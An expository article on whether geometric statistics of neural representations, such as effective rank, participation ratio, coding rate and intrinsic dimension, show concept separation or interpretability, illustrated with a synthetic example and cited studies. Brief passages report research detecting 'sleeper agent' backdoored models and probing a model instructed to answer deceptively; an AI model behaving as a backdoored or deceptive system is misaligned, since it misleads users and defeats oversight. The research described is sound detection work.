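# Do geometric statistics of neural representations measure concept separation or interpretability?

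## What the statistics are and what they are said to show

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Geometric statistics of neural representations describe how the activations for many inputs are arranged in space, such as how many directions they spread over, how tightly they cluster, and how far one group is from another. Researchers use these statistics as evidence about concepts, meaning properties of inputs that they mark with labels such as "contains a cat". A paper may report that a model separates cats from dogs, or that its internal reasoning has become more orderly, and cite a distance or a rank to support the claim. Much of this work is called interpretability research, which tries to understand what networks learn and why they behave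 as they do.

### From activations to a spectrum

A layer's activations for one input form a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, which is the input's representation at that layer. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) uses the layer just before the final classifier of ResNet-50, an image classifier, which gives 2,048 numbers per image. For text, it averages the last layer's vectors over the sentence, because a language model produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, this gives 2,880 numbers per sentence.

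A vector of 2,048 activations is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so 100 pictures of cats give a cloud of 100 points. The cloud can be written as a matrix with $n$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, one per activation. Some papers use many images or sentences as inputs, while others use the successive tokens of a single text, in which case the cloud describes only that text.

Subtracting the average row from every row gives a matrix $X$. The covariance matrix is $X^\top X / n$, a $d$ by $d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each activation, and the other entries measure how much each pair of activations rises and falls together. The table also determines the principal directions, which are the direction in which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on through all $d$ dimensions. The variances along these directions are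 the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and the full list is the spectrum. The eigenvalues are equal when the cloud is a round ball, while a cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones.

Two properties of the spectrum affect every statistic computed from it. First, the spectrum depends on sample size. Because 100 points span at most 99 directions around their mean, a spectrum from 100 images in 2,048 dimensions contains at least 1,949 zeros, whatever the network has learned. Second, the spectrum does not depend on labels, so changing which points are labeled cats and which are labeled dogs leaves the covariance matrix the same.

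### A running example

An artificial data set with a known answer has two equally likely classes, A and B, in 1,000 dimensions. Every coordinate of every point has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The mean of class A is +3 on the first coordinate, the mean of class B is −3, and both means are zero on the other 999. Only the first coordinate therefore encodes the concept "belongs to class A".

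The best linear classifier uses the sign of the first coordinate. It errs only when the noise in that coordinate exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 99.87% of the time. No nonlinear classifier can do better on these data.

This is hard to see in the spectrum. The variance along the first coordinate is 10, of which 1 comes from noise and 9 from the gap between the classes. Every other direction has variance 1. The total is 1,009, so the direction that almost completely determines the class accounts for just under 1% of the variance.

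### The four statistics

Effective rank condenses the spectrum into a single number, which researchers interpret as the number of directions the cloud spreads along. The coding rate estimates how many bits are needed to store the representations at a chosen precision. The Hausdorff distance between two groups is the largest distance from any point in either group to the nearest point in the other. t-SNE plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that neighbors in the original space tend to remain neighbors.

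Of these, only the Hausdorff distance requires the points to be grouped in advance. Effective rank and the plain coding rate ignore labels, though researchers often compute them separately for each class. t-SNE also positions the points without using labels, and researchers color the points by label afterward.

Papers differ a good deal in how much they conclude from such numbers and pictures. *Self-Supervised Image Representation Learning with Geometric Set Consistency* (2022) uses the coding rate modestly, as a measure of how compact each category is. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) goes further and presents a t-SNE plot, with about ten points per concept, as evidence that a method can "effectively distinguish all learned concepts". *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024) includes t-SNE plots and separability scores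 in an "interpretability analysis". *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) divides the distance between two class averages by the spread within the classes, tracks this ratio across layers, and takes it to show where a model begins to "make up its mind" about a concept.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

Such wording conflates four claims: that examples with and without the concept differ in the sample studied, that the concept can be decoded from new inputs, that the network uses it, and that a person can understand it. Some of these claims can be true when others are false, and they need different evidence.

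To show a difference in the sample, a researcher needs labeled examples and some idea of what the statistic would be if the labels meant nothing. For one of their measures, the difference between the covariance matrices of two classes, Ponde and colleagues estimated this by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and recomputing the measure each time. When they compared sentences about computer science with sentences from Shakespeare, the real difference was far outside the range of the shuffled ones in both of their language models. The evidence was weaker when they compared hateful tweets with other tweets. In BERT, an older language model, about one shuffle in eight produced a difference as large as the real one. This kind of check is needed because in 1,000 dimensions a flat boundary can split any 200 points in general position into any two groups, even groups chosen by coin toss, so separating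 such a sample perfectly is not evidence that the labels mean anything.

A concept is decodable if it can be predicted on new inputs, and researchers usually test this with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's representations without changing the network. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the concept if the sum passes a threshold. Its accuracy is measured on inputs held back from training. In the running example, a simple probe that uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights reaches about 99.2% accuracy on new points when trained on 100 examples of each class, and about 87% when trained on ten of each. The concept is equally present in the representations in both cases, and the accuracy is lower in the second because the probe had less training data.

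Probe scores can be misleading. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a probe may pick up something correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so they recommend comparing its accuracy with that of the same kind of probe trained on random labels. A low score from a linear probe does not show that the information is missing, because a nonlinear probe may still find it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence syntax more accurately than linear ones.

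Decodability is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm, where a detector has to flag the right inputs but does not have to explain anything. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector scored above 99% (50% is chance) at telling triggered from untriggered inputs, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior.

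The claim that a network uses a concept needs a different kind of evidence. In the running example, suppose one network answers by the sign of the first of the 1,000 numbers and another by the sign of the second. Both networks have the same cloud, so every statistic of the cloud and the accuracy of every probe are identical, but only the first network uses the class. Telling them apart requires an intervention, which means changing the representation inside the network and observing the output. Exchanging the first coordinate between a point of class A and a point of class B nearly always changes the first network's answers but does not change the second's.

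Researchers do this in real networks mainly by swapping part of a representation for the corresponding part from another input, as here, or by removing part of it. To remove the part of a representation $h$ that a probe with weights $w$ uses, they subtract the component of $h$ along $w$, leaving $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$, and run the rest of the network on the result.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested removal on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took a linear probe for truth and split the model's activations into features, which are directions learned by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Of the 100 features best aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this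 overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only in the probe's 100 flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the overlapping features still flipped more answers than the probe-only ones, but the gap narrowed to about 12% against 8.5%.

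The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, a probe can decode the count from the parts of the last layer that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the same parts flips the answer, even though probes recover little of the count from them. The mismatch is not just due to a shortage of data. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that ordinary least-squares probes on a toy transformer decode their target but fail the intervention test even after training on every possible input.

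Interventions can mislead. Barez and colleagues note that a network may hold the same information in several places, so unchanged behavior after removing it from one does not prove that the network wasn't using it, and that an imprecise removal can damage other information. Still, only interventions give direct evidence that a network uses information. Some researchers, such as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Representation biases*, count a pattern of activity as a representation only insofar as its content can be decoded and intervening on it changes behavior in the expected way. Work on geometric statistics mostly uses the term more loosely, for any vector of activations.

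Testing understanding requires people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something "in understandable terms to a human". They accept measures that involve no human subjects, but only as proxies, which they consider most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on six vision models. The 377 participants in the analysis saw images that strongly activated a feature, then either clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new image or described the feature in words. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, features of a conventionally trained model scored 86 and those of DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose model, scored 71. Yet participants felt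 most confident when describing DINOv2's features, so a feeling of understanding is also poor evidence of interpretability. One measure computed from the models alone, the degree to which a feature's activity concentrates in a small region of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the clicking scores. Six models is a small sample, but a correlation like this gives some reason to use a statistic as a proxy for interpretability.

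A concept can be important in a network without passing this test. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description, so a network could rely heavily on a concept that no participant would name.

Researchers compute effective rank, coding rate, Hausdorff distance and t-SNE from a network's activations, without changing the network or consulting a person. People do look at t-SNE plots, but seeing that two patches of color lie apart doesn't test whether the viewer understands what the network computes. Only a separate experiment can link these statistics to decodability, use or understanding.

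### Effective rank as a measure of "key concepts"

In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that reasons through a series of internal states, 32 by default, instead of writing its steps out in words. Each state is a matrix with one row per token of the answer. They found that the effective rank of these matrices was consistently lower when the answer was correct. In their appendix, they say that effective rank measures "how effectively the model extracts key concepts and reduces noisy features", but they do not establish the link between effective rank and concepts.

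Their formula uses only the singular values of the matrix (its spectrum), which measure its extent along each of its main directions. Nobody labeled concepts or checked which directions held concepts and which held noise. In the running example, the 999 small directions are noise only by definition. The spectrum would look the same if the large direction were noise and one of the small directions held the concept. The paper also treats high entropy of the spectrum as a sign of richer features and high effective rank as a sign of noise, although both are computed from the entropy of the same singular values, squared in one case and not in the other.

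Du and colleagues cite *Diff-eRank* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2024) for the measure. *Diff-eRank* compared the effective rank of trained and untrained language models and described the drop after training as "noise reduction", the removal of redundant dimensions. Du and colleagues added the interpretation in terms of "key concepts".

Du and colleagues ran a proper test of decodability, but on a different property. They trained a small classifier to predict from the internal states whether the answer would be correct. On new problems, it scored close to 1.0 for grade-school arithmetic and around 0.8 for Python programming, where 0.5 is chance, so the states carry information about correctness. This result does not depend on effective rank and would stand even if the effective-rank finding had been the opposite.

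## Effective rank and other measures of dimension

Du and colleagues interpret a low effective rank as a sign that a model has discarded noise, while other researchers value a high effective rank as a sign that a representation is rich. Both groups compute nearly the same number from the spectrum.

### The formulas

Roy and Vetterli proposed effective rank in 2007 as a fractional count of the directions that matter in a matrix. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, compute it from the matrix's singular values, which they divide by their sum to get shares $p_k$ that add up to 1:

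$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

The exponent is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. If $D$ shares are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is $\log D$ and the effective rank is $D$. If one share is nearly 1, the effective rank is also close to 1.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites the same 2007 definition but applies it to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. It calls the result RankMe, after a 2023 proposal by Garrido and colleagues to judge models trained without labels by the rank of their representations. For centered data, each eigenvalue is proportional to the square of a singular value. Squaring increases the largest values' share of the total, so the eigenvalue version is never higher than the singular-value version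 and can be much lower. Results from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

The participation ratio is another count of the same kind, computed from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio also equals $D$ when $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) attributes its popularity to its stability. One extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank of a matrix by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) uses the same formula but calls it "effective dimension".

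Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. The spectral decay exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall off instead of counting directions. It is defined by the approximate fit $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, with the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. A larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues report the exponent alongside RankMe.

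In the running example, the spectrum has one eigenvalue of 10 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The table gives each measure for that cloud and for two altered versions of it. In the first, both class means are at zero, so the first coordinate holds only noise and the concept is gone. In the second, the class means are at ±30 instead of ±3.

| Measure | Means at ±3 | Concept removed | Means at ±30 |
|---|---|---|---|
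| Effective rank, from singular values | 998.5 | 1,000 | 932 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 986 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Participation ratio | 926 | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| Stable rank | 101 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

Removing the concept lowers the best possible classifier's accuracy from 99.87% to 50%, but every measure goes up. The two effective ranks rise by 1.4% or less, which a researcher would probably overlook. Moving the means to ±30 has almost no effect on a classifier that was already nearly perfect, but it lowers the participation ratio from 926 to 4.4. A researcher could correctly report either about four dimensions or over nine hundred for that cloud, depending on the measure. The decay exponent is of little use here because the spectrum isn't a power law. Fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of about 0.01 for the original cloud.

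A concept need not lower these numbers. Suppose the noise in the first coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the class means were at ±0.3. The classes would be as easy to tell apart as before, but the concept would now lie along a direction with less variance than the others, and removing the concept would lower the participation ratio slightly, from 999.2 to 999.0. The sign of the change depends on whether the concept's direction has more or less variance than the rest, not on how well the classes separate. Rescaling single coordinates changes all of these measures, even when a suitably adjusted classifier would do equally well.

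### Bias from small samples

The figures in the table come from the exact covariance matrix, which a researcher never has. Estimated from 200 points drawn from the running example, the participation ratio is about 165 instead of 926.

Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for this bias. If $\gamma$ is the true participation ratio, $P$ the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of recorded neurons, then the value $\hat\gamma$ computed directly from the sample satisfies, on average,

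$$\frac{1}{\hat\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The $Q$ term matters in neuroscience, where electrodes reach only some of the neurons in a brain region. In an artificial network the researcher can read every activation, so the term drops out and the estimate in the example is $1/(1/200 + 1/926) \approx 165$. It rises to about 480 with 1,000 points, and only to about 850 with 10,000.

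The bias comes from pairing each point with itself. The denominator of the participation ratio, the sum of squared eigenvalues, equals the average squared dot product over all pairs of points. For two different points in the example, this averages 1,099, the correct value. When a point is paired with itself, the dot product is the point's squared length, and its square is about a million. In a sample of 200, one pair in 200 is a point paired with itself, which raises the average to about 6,200 and makes the denominator nearly six times too large.

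Chun and colleagues' estimator averages only over distinct inputs (and distinct neurons, if those are also a sample), in both the numerator and the denominator. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. On synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and added noise, the estimator recovered the right value across a wide range of sample sizes. They also tested it on Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 activations per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected participation ratio was far too low at every layer. It still rose toward the middle layers and fell after them, but finer differences between layers were visible only in the corrected version.

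The other measures are biased too. For 200 points from the running example, standard results on random matrices give an effective rank of about 179 from eigenvalues and 193 from singular values, both close to the ceiling of 199. Removing the concept raises the true stable rank from 101 to 1,000, but the stable rank of a 200-point sample rises only from about 65 to just under 100.

This bias depends on sample size, so it can distort comparisons between samples of different sizes. In the running example, class A has a true participation ratio of 1,000, but the uncorrected value is about 91 for a sample of 100 points and about 333 for a sample of 500. A researcher who compares a common category with a rare one will therefore tend to find more dimensions in the common one. The same problem arises when the rows of the matrix are the tokens of a single answer, as in the study by Du and colleagues,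 because the effective rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. Unless the answers are equally long, a difference in rank between correct and incorrect ones may be due to a difference in length.

Noise can also bias the participation ratio upward, the opposite of the bias from limited samples. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, computes the ratio from a table of each token's average representation at a layer, taken over a number of contexts. An average over few contexts is imprecise, and the error spreads about evenly over all 768 directions, which makes the spectrum look flatter than it is. Oskin points out that the problem is worst in better models, where it also matters most. These models adjust a token's representation more to its context, so their averages are noisier. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 across the models in the study.

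Oskin's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves, build a table from each, and compute the covariance between the two tables instead of within one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. The correction changed each model's participation ratio by less than one unit, on values between about 30 and 107, so the noise had not distorted the comparison. The procedure seems to deal fully only with the noise, although Oskin writes that it deals with both biases. Each token still appears in both tables, so it is still paired with itself, which causes the downward bias that Chun and colleagues correct.

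### Intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far count straight directions. A wire bent into a spiral extends in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. Many studies estimate the intrinsic dimension of representations layer by layer, and most find that it rises in the early layers and falls in the later ones. Some interpret the peak as the stage where a network forms abstractions.

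The usual estimators compare distances to near neighbors. In a space of dimension $d$, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. When $d$ is large, a slightly bigger radius takes in many more points, so the second-nearest neighbor is barely farther away than the nearest. The TwoNN estimator uses the ratio of those two distances, and ratios close to 1 give a high estimate of $d$. Related methods use more neighbors.

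Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the rising part of the published pattern cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Nearly every standard layer is a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most some fixed factor and so cannot increase the intrinsic dimension of the data. The estimators are also known to come out too low in high dimensions, but a steady underestimate would still show the right trend, so it cannot explain the rise. A language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so its possible representations at every layer are separate points, which have an intrinsic dimension of zero.

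Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 text prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what the estimates do respond to. In the early layers, the distances to nearer and farther neighbors grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratio closer to 1 and so raised the estimates. The number of activations per layer could not have caused this, because it is constant in these models, and the average angle between representations hardly changed. The entropy of the eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of effective rank, followed a curve very similar to that of the estimates, as it did in image models. They conclude that the estimates probably reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

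The published curves may be meaningful despite the proof. A slab a meter wide and a millimeter thick is three-dimensional, but an estimate based on neighbors a centimeter apart would give about two. A layer that stretched the thickness a thousandfold would raise the estimate to three while the true dimension stayed the same. Curves that rise and fall may reflect this kind of stretching, which is a real change in the representations. But if they mostly follow the entropy of the spectrum, they don't independently support a finding based on effective rank.

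### High rank as richness, low rank as noise removed

RankMe treats a high rank as a good sign, since a model that spreads its representations over many directions gives a later classifier more to use. *Diff-eRank* and Du and colleagues take the opposite view. Yadav combines the two views, using a high dimension in the last layer as a measure of "representation richness" and a large drop in dimension from the first layer to the last as a measure of refinement. Since either a rise or a fall can count as an improvement, a result supports one interpretation only if the researchers said beforehand which change they expected.

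The running example can be altered to fit either account. Reducing the variance of the 999 noise coordinates from 1 to 0.1 lowers the participation ratio from 926 to 110. This change removes noise without improving the best classifier, but it raises the accuracy of a probe trained on ten examples per class from about 87% to above 99%.

With the noise unchanged, adding a second concept on the second coordinate, independent of the first and just as well separated, lowers the participation ratio from 926 to 865. This happens even though the representation now holds more information. The ratio keeps falling as more coordinates each receive a concept, reaching 331 with 91 concepts, and then rises back to 1,000 when every coordinate has one. A ratio of 865 fits a representation with two concepts and also one with 833, so the number of concepts can't be inferred from the participation ratio, even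 when every concept is equally strong and has its own coordinate.

Calling a drop in rank "noise reduction" is a guess unless researchers test whether the small directions are noise, which they can do by removing directions and measuring accuracy. Yadav projected the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to sort pictures into ten classes, onto the nine principal directions with the most variance, out of 512. Accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, so the other 503 directions were not needed for this task. Li, Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar test on language models and got the opposite result. When they kept only the top ten directions, accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 84% to 23% for Pythia-1B and from 97% to 16% for OLMo-2-7B. Removing the top directions and keeping the rest made little difference.

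Low dimension can also make a network look easier to interpret than it is. Oskin trained eight GPT-2-sized language models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data. Five trained normally, and three were clearly worse at predicting text. In the early layers, the average participation ratio was 98 to 107 for the normal models and 30 to 46 for the poor ones. Oskin used each unit's weights to predict the eight tokens that activate it most, and checked the prediction against the model's actual activity. The overlap was 34% to 38% for the normal models and 41% to 49% for the poor ones, so by this measure every poor model was more interpretable than every normal one. Oskin attributes this to collapsed representations having less variety to predict.

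### Does dimension predict performance?

Several groups have checked whether measures of dimension correlate with accuracy or with loss, the error that training minimizes. Neither tests concept separation, but a network that classifies or predicts well must distinguish inputs that call for different outputs. If dimension reliably predicted performance, there would be some indirect reason to take it seriously as a measure of concept separation.

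Kulkarni and colleagues ran the most controlled of these studies. They trained 108 small OLMo-type language models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters, and varied the amount of training text, the batch size (how many texts the model processes before each update), the learning rate and the weight decay (which keeps weights small). Their main measure is the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, the final table of weights that turns a representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This matrix is the same for every input, so its rank describes the model's weights rather than a cloud of representations.

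Across all the models, those with a higher rank of this matrix tended to have a lower loss (rank correlation −0.70). But the rank varied widely among models with nearly the same loss, from about 40% to 80% of its maximum among those with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5. Much of the variation came from the training recipe. Larger batches consistently raised the rank, while the loss first improved and then got worse. Weaker weight decay lowered the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with it. Stopping the learning-rate decay early raised the rank and made the loss worse. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings, the correlation between rank and loss shrank to −0.13, which is not statistically significant.

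An appendix repeats the analysis for the representations of the last token in the final layer, which is closer to what most interpretability papers measure. The raw correlation between rank and loss is +0.77, so models with higher rank tended to be worse. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this largely to model size and the amount of training text, and the correlation was −0.12 once they controlled for all the settings. Adding rank to a formula that already included size, compute and training text explained less than 1% more of the variation in loss.

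These controls may be too strict to rule out any influence of rank, because holding batch size fixed would hide the effect if a larger batch improved a model by raising its rank. But the results do show that rank adds almost no information for someone who knows how a model was trained, and that comparing ranks between models trained differently is risky. The study also weakens the earlier claim that a low-rank unembedding matrix causes small Pythia models to get worse late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model in the same configuration, except for the arrangement of its attention layers, and it did not deteriorate. A version trained on less text with smaller batches reached a much lower rank, and its loss did not deteriorate either.

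Rank did predict a loss of performance in one of their tests. When they stored the weights with fewer bits, which makes models cheaper to run, performance fell most in the models with the most collapsed matrices, including some that had performed well before.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked RankMe and the decay exponent over the course of training, using saved versions of OLMo-2 and Pythia models, mostly with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They computed both measures from the last-token representations of 15,000 texts, enough to keep the small-sample bias modest. The loss fell almost steadily, while the rank dropped quickly at the start, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. As the rank grew, the models' predictions came to resemble simple statistics of which words follow which short phrases. As it shrank again, this resemblance leveled off and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual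 questions, rose sharply. Accuracy on SciQ improved in both phases.

After this first stage of training, fine-tuning on example answers and on human preferences raised RankMe, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved more competition mathematics problems than its predecessor when both had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. This suggests that its answers had become less varied, which fits the idea that a lower rank goes with a narrower range of behavior. Li, Agrawal and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational", and much besides the rank changes during training. Their most useful evidence on mechanism is from a small model they could analyze mathematically, which went through the same three phases only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer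 dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold in language models, so the phases may result from fitting classes of unequal frequency in too few dimensions.

A third kind of comparison is between texts. Li, Livescu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, measured dispersion, the average cosine distance between pairs of representations, which depends only on the angles between them. They grouped 100,000 passages by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In several families of models, the passages that a model predicted well had more dispersed representations than those it predicted badly. They also mixed questions that a model had answered correctly with questions it had answered incorrectly, and found that dispersion rose with the proportion answered correctly. Both results compare inputs that a given model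 handles well with inputs it handles badly, so they may partly reflect the inputs themselves. For example, hard questions that happen to share a topic would lie close together in any model.

Dispersion also differs from effective rank in that it depends on how far the cloud of representations as a whole sits from the origin. For a large sample, dispersion is 1 minus the squared length of the average representation, after each representation is scaled to length 1. Effective rank ignores the cloud's offset from the origin because the data are centered before the covariance matrix is computed. In the running example, the dispersion is about 1 with or without the concept. Adding 100 to the second coordinate of every point lowers the dispersion to about 0.09 and leaves the effective rank unchanged.

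Higher dispersion also does not imply better-separated groups. Li, Livescu and colleagues collected 500 groups of 100 passages, where the passages in each group lead up to the same ten-word phrase, and tracked their representations through training. The distances between groups grew, but so did the distances within them. Their strongest evidence that dispersion matters is that perplexity fell when they added a term to the training objective that pushes representations apart, although such a term could also change other things about the model.

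Yadav's study covers the widest range of architectures. For 52 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the participation ratio of the final representation correlated with accuracy at +0.50, and at +0.67 after controlling for the number of parameters. For eight language models fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was −0.96. Yadav presents both results as evidence that dimension predicts performance across domains, but because the correlation changes sign between the two tasks, dimension is useful for predicting performance on a new task only if one knows which sign to expect.

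The number of classes may explain the reversal. If a network maps each of $C$ equally common classes to a single point, and the points are all equally far apart, the participation ratio is exactly $C - 1$. The ideal value for two classes is therefore 1, and the best of the eight review classifiers had 1.27, while the worst had 4.43. With 1,000 classes the ideal value is 999, so a better model can have more dimensions. Yadav's eleven models, trained on ten classes, also fit this explanation, since their participation ratio rose from 1.9 for the least accurate to 4.2 for the most accurate, still below the ideal value of 9. On this view, the final dimension mostly reflects how many categories the task has and how cleanly the network sorts its inputs into them.

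The abstract also reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and "representation quality" across 15 language models that generate text, including GPT-2 and Qwen models. Quality here means the participation ratio of the last layer. Compression is the logarithm of that same number divided by its value in the first layer, so the two would tend to correlate even if neither were related to performance. Yadav did not measure these models' classification accuracy. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.89.

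Yadav also claims that the relationship is causal. Adding noise to the last hidden layer of three image classifiers raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two changes. But noise directly damages the information in a representation, and the rise in dimension may be a side effect. The sizes of the effects suggest that it is. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the participation ratio rose from under 10 to more than 220, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In DenseNet-121, accuracy fell by 76 points, which must contribute heavily to the pooled correlation. Yadav's other causal argument is that projecting onto a few principal directions lowered the dimension and left accuracy unchanged, but this is evidence that dimension can change without affecting performance.

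### Where the results conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Li, Agrawal and colleagues observed that rank rises and falls in a regular way during a single training run. Rank can still be a poor guide to which of two finished models is better, because the training recipe changes rank throughout the run. The dispersion results concern easy and hard texts within one model and are compatible with either finding. Kulkarni and colleagues also found little relation between the rank of the unembedding matrix and the rank of the representations, so evidence about one does not apply to the other.

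The study by Yadav and the appendix by Kulkarni and colleagues are harder to reconcile. Both compare final-layer representations across many finished models and control for model size. Yadav finds a clear link with accuracy among image classifiers, while Kulkarni and colleagues find almost none with the loss of language models once they account for training settings. The difference in tasks could fully explain the disagreement. But Yadav controlled only for the number of parameters, and the 52 classifiers come from 13 architecture families whose designers used different training recipes. Differences in training settings also shifted rank in the language models. Training a single image architecture under many recipes, with the number of classes held fixed, would show how much of the correlation is due to the recipe.

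## Coding rate and coding rate reduction

Like effective rank and the participation ratio, the coding rate depends only on a spectrum, not on labels. Coding rate reduction is the coding rate of all classes together minus the average coding rate of the separate classes, so it does depend on labels. Researchers have used it to design and train networks and to evaluate networks that others have trained.

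### Packing balls into the data

The formula comes from work on sorting mixed data into groups. In *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006) reasoned that a good grouping lets the data be stored in fewer bits. They therefore needed to estimate how many bits it takes to store a vector with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$.

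If the error is spread evenly over $d$ activations, each has an error variance of $\varepsilon^2/d$. The stored copy of a point then lies in a small ball around the original, and storing the point amounts to recording which ball it is in. The number of balls needed is roughly the volume that the data fill, including the error, divided by the volume of one ball. For data with covariance $\Sigma$, the first volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det(\Sigma + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{d} I)}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the determinant, $\det$, is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. The volume of a ball is proportional to $\sqrt{\det(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{d} I)}$, with the same constant. Dividing and taking the logarithm gives the coding rate:

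$$R(Z,\varepsilon) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2}\,Z^\top Z\Big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\Big(1+\frac{d\,\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

$Z$ has one row for each of the $n$ inputs, and $Z^\top Z/n$, which has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, estimates $\Sigma$. With a natural logarithm, the rate is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A direction adds almost nothing to the rate if its variance is far below $\varepsilon^2/d$. The formula assumes the data have mean zero, and it is most accurate for Gaussian data and small $\varepsilon$.

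In the running example, allowing an error of 0.1 per coordinate ($\varepsilon^2 = 10$) gives a coding rate of about 2,309 nats. Removing the concept lowers the rate by 1.1 nats, while halving the permitted error raises it by 689. Two coding rates are therefore comparable only if they were computed at the same precision, and even then one concept can contribute very little to the rate.

### Subtracting the rate of each class

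Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, proposed training networks to maximize the coding rate of all representations minus the weighted average rate of the classes:

$$\Delta R = R(Z,\varepsilon) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,R(Z_k,\varepsilon)$$

$Z_k$ holds the $n_k$ representations of class $k$. The difference is never negative, and it is large when the representations together fill a large volume but each class fills a small one. Scaling up all the representations also increases the difference, so Yu and colleagues fix their scale, for example by giving every vector a length of 1.

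The table gives values for two equally common classes in two dimensions, with vectors of length 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

| Arrangement of the classes | Coding rate reduction (nats) | Error of the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One point each, at right angles | 0.511 | 0% |
| One point each, 71° apart | 0.477 | 0% |
| At right angles, but 1% of each class at the other's point | 0.477 | 1% |
| One point each, in opposite directions | 0 | 0% |
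| Both at the same point | 0 | 50% |

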